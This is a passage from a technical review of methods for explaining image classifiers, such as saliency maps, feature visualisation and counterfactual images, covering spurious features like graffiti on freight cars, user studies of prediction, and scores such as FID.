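It is less clear how much feature visualisation contributed to these findings. Neuhaus and colleagues say that the components and the training photographs would in principle be enough to identify a spurious feature, and that the synthesised picture mainly helps to judge whether the feature is harmful. The choice of components also mattered. Salient ImageNet used five single neurons per class, which often responded to much the same pictures. It listed 630 spurious features, by a looser standard, but missed both the graffiti and the bird feeder.

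Later networks have the same biases in weaker form. Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features and estimated how often a network assigns higher confidence to a class for a real picture of it than for a picture with only the feature. A perfect network would score 1, and one that couldn't tell the pictures apart would score 0.5. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.80 when trained on ImageNet alone and 0.91 when trained first on a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Some of the spurious features, such as flags and bird feeders, are classes of their own in that version. All the photographs had misled at least two of four classifiers, so the scores don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

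### Features missing from the available pictures

The search through ImageNet needed training pictures with graffiti, and an investigator who has received a finished network may have none. The last row of the table above simulates this case by comparing maps of biased and normal networks on pictures without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning of the bias. The numbers are less decisive, because apart from guided backpropagation the similarities were all between 0.32 and 0.42, which counts as weak similarity on their own scale, so the maps did differ. But an investigator normally has only one network and no unbiased version to compare it with, and the differences can't have shown a tag that wasn't in the pictures.

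A counterfactual image can add something that the photograph lacks. In the freight-car example with the score b + 3g − 2, a clean car doesn't get the label even though its body is already at full strength (b = 1), so it can only get the label if graffiti is added until g passes 1/3. Any method that searches for the smallest successful change would have to add graffiti, provided its image generator can draw it on a freight car. Neither Adebayo's group nor Casper's tested counterfactual images, so the evidence for this advantage over heat maps comes from how the method works and from individual examples.

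Casper and colleagues did test methods that synthesise an input from scratch. They took seven tools from earlier work:

- four versions of classic feature visualisation, which maximised either the class score or the ten inner neurons with the most influence on it, and represented the image either as waves or as the output of a small pattern-producing network;
- an adversarial patch, meaning a small picture optimised to produce the target label wherever it appears in a photograph;
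- a similar patch made by adjusting the inner activations of a trained GAN;
- TABOR, a tool designed to recover planted triggers.

Two new tools build on the GAN patches, which had done best. One retrains the generator to produce many different patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches about 265,000 pieces of real images for those that the network represents in much the same way as the synthetic patches. Its results are easier to describe because they come from real images.

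Each tool made 100 pictures per association, and people saw the ten best. They then picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. A hundred people judged each tool, and another hundred saw the pictures from all nine tools together. The most successful tools were the two GAN methods, SNAFUE, and the version of feature visualisation that combined the class score with the pattern-producing network. None of the nine tools led people to the right answer more than half of the time.

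The multiple-choice format makes all the methods look more effective than they are. If 50 per cent of answers were right and everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed, only about 43 per cent of people would have recognised it, and even they could see the correct answer among the options. An investigator without a list that includes "fork" might see a vaguely fork-shaped pattern and never think of cutlery.

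Maximising the class score worked better than maximising inner neurons. Casper and colleagues suggest this is because a trigger affects a pattern of many neurons, while pictures of single neurons also show many things unrelated to the trigger. Versions of feature visualisation that represent the image as waves were among the worst tools, although many of the best-known pictures were made that way. People did best on average when shown the output of all nine tools, but the lead wasn't statistically significant.

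Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools achieve more than attribution tools with less information. That is a fair description, because the synthesis tools had no pictures containing the trigger. But the study didn't measure the difference directly, since the two families did different tasks. The attribution tools had to locate a picture inserted in the photograph, and a program scored their maps. The synthesis tools had to suggest what the trigger was, and people scored their pictures.

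SNAFUE also found associations that nobody had planted. In an ordinary ImageNet network, adding a picture of a cat to a photograph of an envelope could change the label to "carton", presumably because cats like to sit in boxes. Adding young children to a tandem could change it to "tricycle". Both errors resemble CLIP's confusion of stone and steel arch bridges, which DiG-IN found by searching through Stable Diffusion. In all three cases the researchers began with a class or a pair of classes, without a particular spurious feature in mind.

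### Features spread over the picture

Neither family did well on features without a location. The four attribution methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested all did poorly on the blurred background, even when the investigator knew about it and looked at blurred pictures. None of the nine synthesis tools revealed the visual styles in the 2023 benchmark. Several of them produce a patch to insert in a photograph, which is a poor way to show a style, but feature visualisation can use the whole image and also failed, as did TABOR after Casper's group adapted it to change every pixel.

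Sorting saliency maps into clusters could in principle help find unnamed biases. The maps don't have to be legible, as long as pictures with the spurious feature produce a different kind of map from pictures without it. The program can also use credits from a deeper layer, where overlapping features may be easier to separate than in the pixels. Delzer and Bender tested this in April 2026 on networks trained with few pictures and very strong biases. In most of their datasets, the smallest groups had ten pictures out of 1,000. One such group was blond men, in a dataset where nearly all the blond people were women.

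They then tried to correct the networks and measured success by average group accuracy, which is the mean accuracy across four groups of pictures: two classes, each with the feature present or absent. A network that relied entirely on the spurious feature would get two groups right and two wrong, averaging 50 per cent. The table shows one version of each dataset, and its third column gives the share of pictures in the least accurate cluster that belonged there.

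| Task | Spurious feature | Least accurate cluster | Average group accuracy before and after counterfactual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 82% | 51.1%, 94.5% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 20% | 51.3%, 79.6% |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 63% | 72.5%, 83.9% |
| Tumour or healthy tissue | Colour tint of the hospital's images | 65% | 75.4%, 75.4% |
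| Blond or not | Gender | No usable clusters | 72.7%, 79.1% |

Clustering worked reliably only for the brightness of the background, which covers the picture but is very simple. It was unreliable even for the watermark, which has a fixed place and closely resembles the copyright notice that made the technique famous. The results may differ because every picture here contained the watermark and only its opacity varied. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew most of the boundaries by hand on a two-dimensional plot. They doubt that someone who didn't know what to look for could have drawn the same boundaries.

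In two of the failures in the table, the program found a feature that nobody had named beforehand. It separated out a few tissue images with a black bar across them, all from one class, and it grouped portraits by background colour. Delzer and Bender count both as errors because they were looking for tint and gender. But a network could well have learned either feature, so an investigator would want to know about both. The study didn't test whether the networks relied on them.

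#### Correcting a network with counterfactual images

The last column of the table shows *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, which doesn't require anyone to sort the pictures into groups. A program makes counterfactual images for the biased network, and a teacher decides whether each one really belongs to the new class. Suppose the network changes its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" because the watermark has become bolder, although the mouth hasn't changed. The teacher says the person still isn't smiling. The picture then goes into the training set with the label "not smiling", and the network learns from many such pictures that a bold watermark doesn't mean a smile. The method discards images in which the mouth did change, because the training set already has plenty like them.

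The teacher only has to recognise a smile, so the method can correct a bias like the watermark without anyone having named it. It had the highest average group accuracy of five correction methods on six of nine datasets and came second on two more, even though the other four methods were given correct group labels. On the remaining dataset, the tissue images in the table, the average didn't improve, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent.

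These results warrant caution for two reasons. First, the teacher in these experiments was another network, trained on data without the bias, which nobody would have in practice. Delzer and Bender use it as a stand-in for a human expert, but it also supplied information that the competing methods lacked. Second, Bender, who wrote the study with Delzer, also helped develop counterfactual knowledge distillation and SCE, the program that made the counterfactual images. The results may still be right, but a test by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence.

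#### Rail tracks

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (October 2026), Bender, Kunz and colleagues use a method called DiDAE to try both to correct a network and to tell a person what was wrong with it. They also point out that SCE produces varied counterfactual images by changing different regions of the picture, which doesn't work when two features overlap or when one of them covers the whole image.

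DiDAE makes its changes in the representation of the picture instead. A pretrained network such as CLIP turns a photograph into a list of numbers z. A dictionary contains directions in the space of such lists, each of which ideally stands for one concept. To change one concept, DiDAE computes

z′ = z + δ · v,

where v is the direction and δ the size of the step. A diffusion model then turns z′ back into a picture, with the noise recovered from the original photograph to preserve its layout. The size of the step comes from real data. If the photograph has a value of 0.2 on the direction and real photographs range from 0 to 0.9, DiDAE raises the value by 0.7 or lowers it by 0.2. No gradients are necessary, so on the simplest dataset it made 48 counterfactual images a second, compared with 0.02 for SCE.

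To find out which of thousands of directions a classifier uses, DiDAE first fits a simple linear approximation to the classifier and keeps the few directions that matter. It then generates the edited pictures and runs the real classifier on them. It counts a change of label only if analysing the new picture confirms that the intended concept moved the right way. For a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, the approximation predicted that one direction would change the label in 309 pictures, but only 4 passed the check. For the jet of water, which Bender and colleagues had deliberately made a stronger cue in this dataset, the numbers were 444 and 92.

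They also tried the method on freight cars and passenger cars from ImageNet, without strengthening any cue. The classifier used DINOv3 features, and the dictionary was a public one with 6,144 directions. The direction with the most verified changes altered the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. Rail tracks, a new discovery, came second with 40 verified changes, and graffiti came third. Neuhaus's search had found graffiti four years earlier, using a different method and a much older network. Finding it again supports the view that the bias comes from ImageNet rather than from any one design.

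"Tracks" means a central view down a railway line that recedes into the distance, which is more a composition than an object. The edits often rebuilt the whole scene and left no car in it, yet the classifier labelled it "freight car". That would have been hard to show with a heat map. But the edits are far from minimal, so it is unclear which part of the new scene changed the label. A simple check would be to test the classifier on photographs of empty tracks, like the photographs of graffiti that Neuhaus and colleagues collected.

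Correcting the classifier raised its average group accuracy from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent, an improvement too small to prove much. Before the correction, the classifier misclassified one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Getting one more of those freight cars right would raise that group's accuracy by 3.6 points and the average of the four groups by 0.9, more than the reported gain. Bender, who was already familiar with the problem, decided which directions were spurious. The fireboat classifier is better evidence, since its average rose from 95.5 to 98.1 per cent, but the researchers knew about the water jet beforehand.

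DiDAE can also find only what its dictionary contains. If no direction corresponds to a scanner's tint or a kind of blur, the ranking will leave it out, and the output will not show that anything is missing. Some directions had unhelpful automatic names. The one for the car body was called "bin", and its meaning became clear only from the edited pictures.

### Kinds of bias and the four methods

| Kind of feature | Saliency map | Classic feature visualisation | Counterfactual image | Search through a trained image generator |
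|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a place in the picture (tag, graffiti) | Marks it if the picture contains it, but often raises false alarms | Helped to find 322 features in ImageNet, alongside photographs and heat maps | DiDAE found graffiti without a hint; a mask in the wrong place can hide the feature | GAN patches were among the best tools for planted triggers, but people were right less than half of the time |
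| Spread over the picture (blur, tint, scene) | Failed on blur; clustering was reliable only for simple brightness | Failed on planted styles | Corrected several such biases, with one clear failure; DiDAE found the view down the tracks | GAN patches failed on styles; DEXTER found words for the backgrounds of birds |
| Missing from the available pictures | Can't show it | Needs no pictures; people were right less than half of the time | Can add it if the generator can draw it; no controlled test | Needs no pictures; found CLIP's errors with bridges and spoons |

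The cells for saliency maps are based mostly on controlled tests by researchers who were looking for failures, while those for counterfactual images are based largely on work by the people who developed the methods, who report successes more readily. Counterfactual images may therefore look better partly because nobody has yet tested them as severely.

None of these studies ran all four methods on the same biased networks. A fair comparison would include features of all three kinds and give every method the same pictures and computing time. People who didn't know the feature in advance would describe it in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Some of the networks should have no bias, because a method that suggests a spurious feature for every network would otherwise look best.

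## Do the explanations help people predict what a network does?

Someone who has learned from an explanation how a classifier works should be able to predict its response to a new or altered picture. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) give this as their reason for testing explanations by prediction. For example, someone who understands the freight-car score b + 3g − 2 will expect the classifier to apply the label to a graffitied wall but not to a clean freight car. Running the classifier on both pictures shows whether they are right.

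Asking people which explanation they prefer doesn't test whether they can predict what a network does. The volunteers who preferred DiG-IN's counterfactual images to DVCE's made no predictions, and neither did the crowd workers who rated DEXTER's reports. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people likewise rated counterfactuals for tabular data on qualities such as how satisfying they were. Ratings don't always match understanding. *GANterfactual*, a 2022 study of a pneumonia classifier, compared counterfactual X-rays with two kinds of heat map, one of them produced by LIME. People who saw the LIME maps trusted the classifier about as much as people who saw counterfactuals, but predicted its decisions much less accurately.

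Prediction tests also need a control group that sees no explanations. If a network labels 90 per cent of photographs correctly, anyone who recognises the objects can predict 90 per cent of its labels without knowing anything about the network.

### Choosing the image that excites a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether classic feature visualisation helps people predict what excites a channel in Inception V1. People saw two photographs, one that excited the channel strongly and one that hardly did, and had to pick the one that excited it strongly. They also saw reference images of what the channel responds to most and least, which were either synthetic images made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues or ImageNet photographs.

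In a study by Borowski and colleagues, people shown synthetic feature visualisations were right 82 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The visualisations clearly helped, since people did little better than chance without reference images. But photographs, which the study included as a simple baseline, helped more. With them, people were right 92 per cent of the time, about 3.7 seconds faster, and more confident. Photographs also did better when people saw only one reference image, at 73 per cent compared with 65 per cent for synthetic images. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing channels known for their clear visualisations made no significant difference.

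The first experiment had only 10 participants and the second 23, although later work with far more people confirmed the main result. A more serious limitation is that participants can choose correctly without knowing what causes the response. If a channel responds only to the ball in photographs of a dog with a tennis ball, the reference photographs and the correct answer will both contain dogs, so someone who wrongly concludes that the channel detects dogs will still choose correctly. A synthetic image of a ball without a dog would explain the channel better, but wouldn't raise participants' scores.

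### Covering part of the image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that does test whether people can tell if a unit responds to the dog or the ball. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. One copy had the square where it reduced the unit's response most, and the other had it where it reduced the response least. People had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. If the unit responds to the ball, someone who thinks it detects dogs would choose the copy with the dog visible and the ball covered, and be wrong.

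Each of five groups had 50 online participants. The synthetic images should have had an advantage here, since their defenders say such images isolate causes.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic visualisations | 68% |
| Photographs, a mixture of photographs and visualisations, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

All the aids helped a little, and the differences between them weren't significant. If people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, a score of 68 per cent would mean that they knew it in 36 per cent of trials, compared with 20 per cent without any aid. Simple rules, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible, reached 63 per cent without any reference images. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness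 probably doesn't explain the low scores.

People who look at synthetic images predict this kind of change no better than people who look at ordinary photographs, though the synthetic images may still isolate causes. Zimmermann and colleagues also acknowledge that a square of fixed size may not cover exactly the part that matters.

### Larger networks and weaker responses

These experiments used a network from 2014. Larger networks might have clearer units, because they have room to give each feature its own unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs on nine networks. The smallest, GoogLeNet (another name for Inception V1), has 6.8 million parameters, and the largest, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million. Two of the nine were trained on 400 million captioned web images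 instead of about a million images from ImageNet. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

Neither larger networks nor more training data made the units easier to predict. With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and they did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for all nine networks. Training a ResNet-50 on adversarial examples made its synthetic images more helpful, but still much less helpful than photographs.

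The most worrying result is how badly people did when the photographs they had to judge were slightly less extreme. These were originally the most extreme in ImageNet, but for two networks the researchers chose them from around the 99th percentile, so about 1 per cent of ImageNet activated the unit even more strongly. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references, and nearly to chance with synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues' theorem about a unit's extremes covers only the worst case, but here people struggled with ordinary units in trained networks.

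None of these networks is recent, and Cammarata's retrained version of Inception V1 gives some reason to expect better results today. Repeating the prediction task on the retrained network would show whether the neurons he found easy to interpret are also easier to predict, including at the 99th percentile.

### Heat maps and similar photographs

Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photograph. For each prediction, everyone saw 12 similar photographs with the network's decisions, including some mistakes. Half of the participants also saw heat maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation. This half predicted correctly 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for the others, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.045). The maps drew attention to the features they highlighted, but this rarely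 helped people predict the network's decision on another picture. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios and found that the usefulness of the same attribution methods varied widely from one scenario to another.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared heat maps with a much simpler aid, the three most similar training photographs from the class the network had chosen. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the network's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. The network had misclassified two thirds of the test images, half of these because of an adversarial change.

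| Aid, in addition to the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation, a heat map of the pixels that best preserve the class score | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map of the most noticeable object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM was no more useful than a heat map unrelated to the classifier. Showing people similar photographs helped more, probably because they could see that the bird in the picture didn't match the birds in the class. Similar photographs didn't help with dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart, and seemed to make people accept wrong labels. The ranking depends on the mix of test images. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs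 in practice, similar photographs gave the best result for dogs too, at 82.9 per cent.

This task tests whether people can catch the network's mistakes, which is useful but different from predicting them. Someone who knows birds can reject a wrong label without knowing why the network chose it.

### Counterfactual images of artificial animals

Counterfactual images have had fewer tests of this kind. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), only a handful of papers had tested them on users with image data. The most careful test is in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022), for which Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues built an artificial dataset so that they would know the right answers.

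The dataset, Two4Two, contains two imaginary animals, each made of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchy has the same pair moved outwards. In a narrow range between these positions, the legs don't show which animal it is. In these ambiguous cases, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a network could gain accuracy by learning the colour. The blocks also tended to be rounder in clear Stretchies, but their shape gave no extra information in the ambiguous cases. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

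A bias in the data doesn't guarantee a bias in the network, so Sixt and colleagues measured what their network had learned. They changed one attribute at a time and recorded how often the decision flipped. They also used R² to measure how consistently each attribute pushed the score in one direction, where 1 is a perfectly linear effect and 0 is none. R² was 0.93 for the legs, 0.75 for colour, 0.31 for block shape and practically zero for the background, bending and rotation.

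Their network was invertible, meaning that it turns a picture into a list of features z from which it can recover the picture exactly. The class score is w·z + b, where w is a list of weights. To make a counterfactual, a program adds αw to z, which raises the score by α(w·w), and converts the result back into a picture. For example, if w = (3, 4) and α = 0.2, the score rises by 5. The classifier generates the picture itself, so no second model can introduce its own biases.

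The 240 participants each saw one of three explanations: rows of counterfactual images, concepts that a program had found and highlighted in example pictures, or a plain grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's score. They then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network. The table shows the results for the 192 people whose answers passed the checks.

| Attribute | Decisions flipped by changing it | Correct with plain grid | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with concepts |
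|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of legs | 41.7% | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour of animal | 7.1% | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape of blocks | 3.9% | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Colour of background | 2.6% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 3.5–3.6% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, the counterfactuals weren't significantly better than the plain grid. They were better for the legs and for colour, which was the hardest bias to see in the grid, but worse for the background. The counterfactuals changed the background very slightly, and 12 people who noticed took this as evidence that the background mattered. So an edit that affects several things at once can mislead people even without a separate generator.

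Participants who were shown concepts predicted the network's behaviour less accurately than they would have by guessing. Many expected the program to highlight only a relevant feature, but it often highlighted the whole animal, so they couldn't tell whether legs, colour or shape mattered. Heat maps have the same problem when features overlap.

Marking attributes on a list is easier than discovering them, and the same was true when people picked planted triggers from eight options. Marking attributes is also not quite the same as predicting the network's output, though an attribute counts as relevant because changing it changes the output. Whether block shape is relevant is debatable, since changing it flipped the decision hardly more often than changing posture did.

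### Predicting a pneumonia classifier

*GANterfactual* tests directly whether counterfactual images help people predict a network's output, and the result looks much more favourable. In the study, 118 participants guessed whether a network would diagnose pneumonia in each of 12 X-rays, half of which it had misclassified. A slider gradually turned the X-ray into its counterfactual or added a heat map. People with counterfactuals predicted more accurately than those with heat maps from relevance propagation or LIME, by about one and a half standard deviations (d = 1.47 and 1.55), which is very large for a study of this kind.

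However, the participants saw a counterfactual of the same X-ray for which they had to predict the network's diagnosis. The image generator always changes the X-ray towards the opposite diagnosis. If the lungs become cloudier as the slider moves, anyone who associates cloudy lungs with pneumonia can infer that the network classified the original as healthy. A heat map doesn't reveal the diagnosis in this way, so the counterfactuals' advantage might disappear on an X-ray without its own explanation.

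A second result from the same study is more convincing. When participants described afterwards, in their own words, what the network relied on, those who had seen counterfactuals mentioned the cloudiness of the lungs more often, while those who had seen heat maps often named organs or regions instead. The paper suggests that counterfactuals had an advantage here because the decision depended on texture, and they may help less where the position of an object matters. The study also had no group without explanations.

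### Better images and harder tasks

Defenders of these methods can reply that most of the experiments used images made with older techniques. The studies of single units used the 2017 version of feature visualisation, and the counterfactuals were made with an invertible network and a GAN rather than a diffusion model.

The reply has some support. Fel and colleagues gave 174 people a version of the covered-square task for class scores. The 2017 method didn't help significantly compared with no images, but MACO did. It roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer when a mask hid unimportant areas of the pictures, and multiplied them by 2.5 without the mask. Someone who would otherwise be right 60 per cent of the time would be right about 75 per cent of the time with the mask and 79 per cent without it. People found the vision transformer harder to predict than the two older networks. The experiment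 had no group that saw ordinary photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO overcomes the main objection to feature visualisation.

Their pilot study also shows how well people can predict using common sense alone. When the squares were placed as in the 2021 experiment, people with no aid were right 83 per cent of the time, because one square often covered only background. The researchers then moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

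Another reply is that the tasks are too simple to resemble real research, in which people study many units and run follow-up experiments. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) cautions that testing one neuron at a time may not be advisable, because a network may spread a feature over several neurons, which is a fair objection to the studies of units. But it is hard to argue that the tasks were so simple that they hid a benefit, because accuracy fell when the photographs became only slightly less extreme.

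No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether diffusion-made images help people predict what a classifier will do. In *ProDG* (2026), people rated generated images of typical class features and chose which of two explanations matched a photograph. They did better than chance on ImageNet, but the task didn't involve predicting what the network would do. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a prediction test in which people learn from heat maps that overlap with the true evidence by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, but it uses time series and a simulated classifier. So far, only examples and ratings support the claim that realistic images help people understand classifiers better.

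### An experiment that would decide

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a study of language models, uses a design that would suit image classifiers. The predictor sees an input, the model's answer and an altered input, then predicts the model's answer to the altered input, first without an explanation and then with one. The difference between the two predictions measures what the explanation added. A study with human participants would need a control group that predicts twice without an explanation, because people may improve with practice.

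For image classifiers, the groups would receive the same number of pictures and the same time to study them:

- photographs with the network's decisions;
- those photographs with heat maps;
- classic feature visualisations, made with MACO;
- counterfactual images from a diffusion model;
- images found by searching through the same diffusion model;
- images that the diffusion model makes from the class name alone, without the classifier.

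Everyone would then predict the network's decisions on new, real photographs, including pairs that differ in only one feature, such as a freight car before and after cleaning. The test photographs would come without explanations, so nobody could read the answer off an explanation, as participants could in the X-ray study.

Many of the test photographs should be ones where the network does something unexpected. If it behaves as common sense suggests on 80 out of 100 photographs, someone who has learned nothing about it can still predict 80 correctly. An explanation that teaches a quarter of the participants to predict every case then raises the average only to 85. If the network does something unexpected on half of the photographs, the same explanation raises the average from 50 to 62.5.

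The experiment wouldn't need an enormous sample. If accuracy is around 65 per cent, about 1,400 independent answers per group would give the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups. Answers from the same person aren't fully independent, so more would be needed, but Fel and colleagues already collected about 2,500 per group.

If the diffusion-based images helped people predict the network better than photographs shown with its decisions, the extra effort of using a generator would be justified. If they helped no more than images made from the class name alone, people would have learned about the class or the generator rather than the classifier. If counterfactuals helped only with photographs similar to the ones they explained, they would be useful for understanding single decisions but not for predicting the network more generally.

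## Scoring explanation images without people

Studies with people are slow, and their results depend heavily on the task, so most papers on counterfactual images rely on scores that a program can compute for thousands of pictures. Researchers rarely know the true reason for a network's decision unless they planted it themselves, so they usually can't check an explanation against it. Instead, they score properties that a good explanation should have, such as changing the decision or looking real, and hope that the explanation is also faithful.

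### The usual scores

| Score | What the program computes | What can score well without explaining anything |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of attempts that change the decision | An adversarial change |
| Pixel distance | Total difference between the colour values of the two pictures | An adversarial change |
| Perceptual distance (LPIPS) | Difference between the pictures' activations in a pretrained network, which matches human judgements better than pixel distance | Any change that people can hardly see |
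| FID | Difference between the statistics of two sets of pictures | Photographs left almost as they were |
| Sparsity | How far the change is limited to a few attributes | A clear change to one irrelevant attribute, with an adversarial change added |
| Diversity | How much several counterfactuals for one photograph differ | Random differences that have no bearing on the decision |

FID needs more explanation because papers use it so often. A program passes every picture through Inception v3 and records a list of features. It then compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

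FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

For a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature's average is 3 in the photographs and 4 in the counterfactuals, and its standard deviations are 2 and 1, FID is 1 + 1 = 2. The formula doesn't link a counterfactual to the photograph it came from, so a program that returned a random photograph from the same collection for every request would get an FID close to zero.

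Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, tested such scores on three methods. One followed the classifier's gradient in pixel space and made tiny changes, another added guidance from an autoencoder, and the third used an invertible network and made larger, more realistic changes. On handwritten digits, the gradient method scored better than the invertible network on both pixel distance (16 compared with 99) and FID (25 compared with 38). But a second classifier assigned the new label to only 48 per cent of the gradient method's digits, compared with 92 per cent of the invertible network's. In one case, the distance for a 7 that still looked like a 7 was about a tenth of the distance for a picture that had actually become a 9.

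On photographs of faces, FID ranked the invertible network first, at 98 compared with 206, so FID can work on one dataset and mislead on another. Two older scores based on autoencoders hardly distinguished the three methods on faces. On digits, one of them gave a better score to an almost black picture than to a legible 8, presumably because an autoencoder can reconstruct a black picture with little error.

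Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend combining a realism score with the score from the second classifier, which they call the oracle score. For data with several labels, they propose the label variation score, which measures how much a counterfactual changes the predictions of a separate classifier for each label. Adding make-up to a face should also change the prediction for "lipstick", but probably not the one for "smiling". A person can look at the changes for each label and decide which are acceptable.

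The second classifier is a weak point, however. When Hvilshøj and colleagues stored the same digits on a different numerical scale and trained a new second classifier for that scale, the gradient method's oracle score rose from 48 to 73 per cent. The counterfactuals were the same, so the difference came from the new classifier.

### A network that has learned nothing

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, ran a control that had been applied to saliency maps five years earlier. They used DVCE to explain six trained ImageNet classifiers and an AlexNet with random weights. They generated 92,400 pictures, including those from variants of the method. The table shows results for four of the seven networks on changes between similar classes, such as cheetah and leopard.

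| Network under study | It chose the target class | Other trained classifiers chose it | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples | 84% | 66–76% | 0.38 | 1.87 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 95% | 28–54% | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 0.32 | 1.16 |
| AlexNet with random weights | 0% | 14–23% | 0.26 | 1.18 |

The random network has the best perceptual distance of all seven, and its FID is practically the same as the trained AlexNet's. Two of the standard scores therefore look fine even though there was nothing to explain, and the problem is visible only in the flip rate.

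Other classifiers still classified about a fifth of the random network's pictures as the target class. Väth and colleagues traced this to the robust helper classifier in DVCE. Without the helper, the share fell to 4 per cent or less, which supports the objection that the helper produces much of what people see in DVCE's pictures.

ConvNeXt, by contrast, still chose the target class for 83 per cent of the pictures when the helper was removed, but the other classifiers did so for only 1 to 20 per cent. Most of these changes were probably adversarial. Even with the helper, agreement was often below half, though Väth and colleagues don't necessarily count this against DVCE. If a classifier relies on features that don't belong to the class, a faithful counterfactual will change those features, and other classifiers may be right to ignore the change. This defence is fair, but it could also be made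 for a method that produced adversarial noise, so agreement between classifiers can't show whether an explanation is bad or is a good explanation of a bad classifier.

### Fidelity, understandability and sufficiency

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers in the field have focused too much on image quality and small changes. They start from three aims that Swartout and Moore set out in 1993 for explaining expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules.

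*Fidelity* means that the explanation describes what the network does. For a counterfactual, the change should be plausible and the network should respond to it strongly. An image generator keeps the change plausible, but the class score can have small irregularities even among realistic pictures. Suppose the score falls steadily from 2 to −2 as the background gets brighter, except for a brief dip below zero near the start. A search for the smallest change that makes the score negative will stop in the dip and miss the general trend.

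*Understandability* means that few things change, and that they change clearly. If a face is on the border between "smiling" and "serious", changing the mouth clearly is better than changing many unrelated pixels slightly, even if it alters the image more in total. *Sufficiency* means that the user gets enough information to act on. A network may use several cues, so the user needs several different counterfactuals for each photograph.

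To measure fidelity, Bender and colleagues train a copy of the network. The copy starts from different random weights and learns to imitate the original's outputs. The *non-adversarial rate* is the share of successful flips that also change the copy's decision:

NA = N(both flip) / N(original flips).

They add the *dominant rate* for data with two competing cues:

DR = R(actual) / R(true).

R(true) is the share of conflicts between cues in which the network follows the stronger cue, and R(actual) is the share of counterfactuals that change that cue. If the network follows the background in 90 per cent of conflicts, but 45 per cent of the counterfactuals change the background, DR is 50 per cent.

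The other two scores need an encoder e, which turns a picture into a short list of meaningful attributes. For the CelebA portraits, this is a network that scores 40 attributes such as hair colour and smiling. With Δ = e(x) − e(x′) for a photograph x and its counterfactual x′,

sparsity = 1 − avg|Δ| / max|Δ|,

diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂).

The average leaves out the largest entry. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes made by two counterfactuals for the same photograph. Suppose the first changes hair colour, gender and smile by (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Its sparsity is 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.875. If the second changes them by (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the cosine similarity between Δ₁ and Δ₂ is 0.17/0.66 = 0.26, so the diversity is 1 − 0.26 = 0.74.

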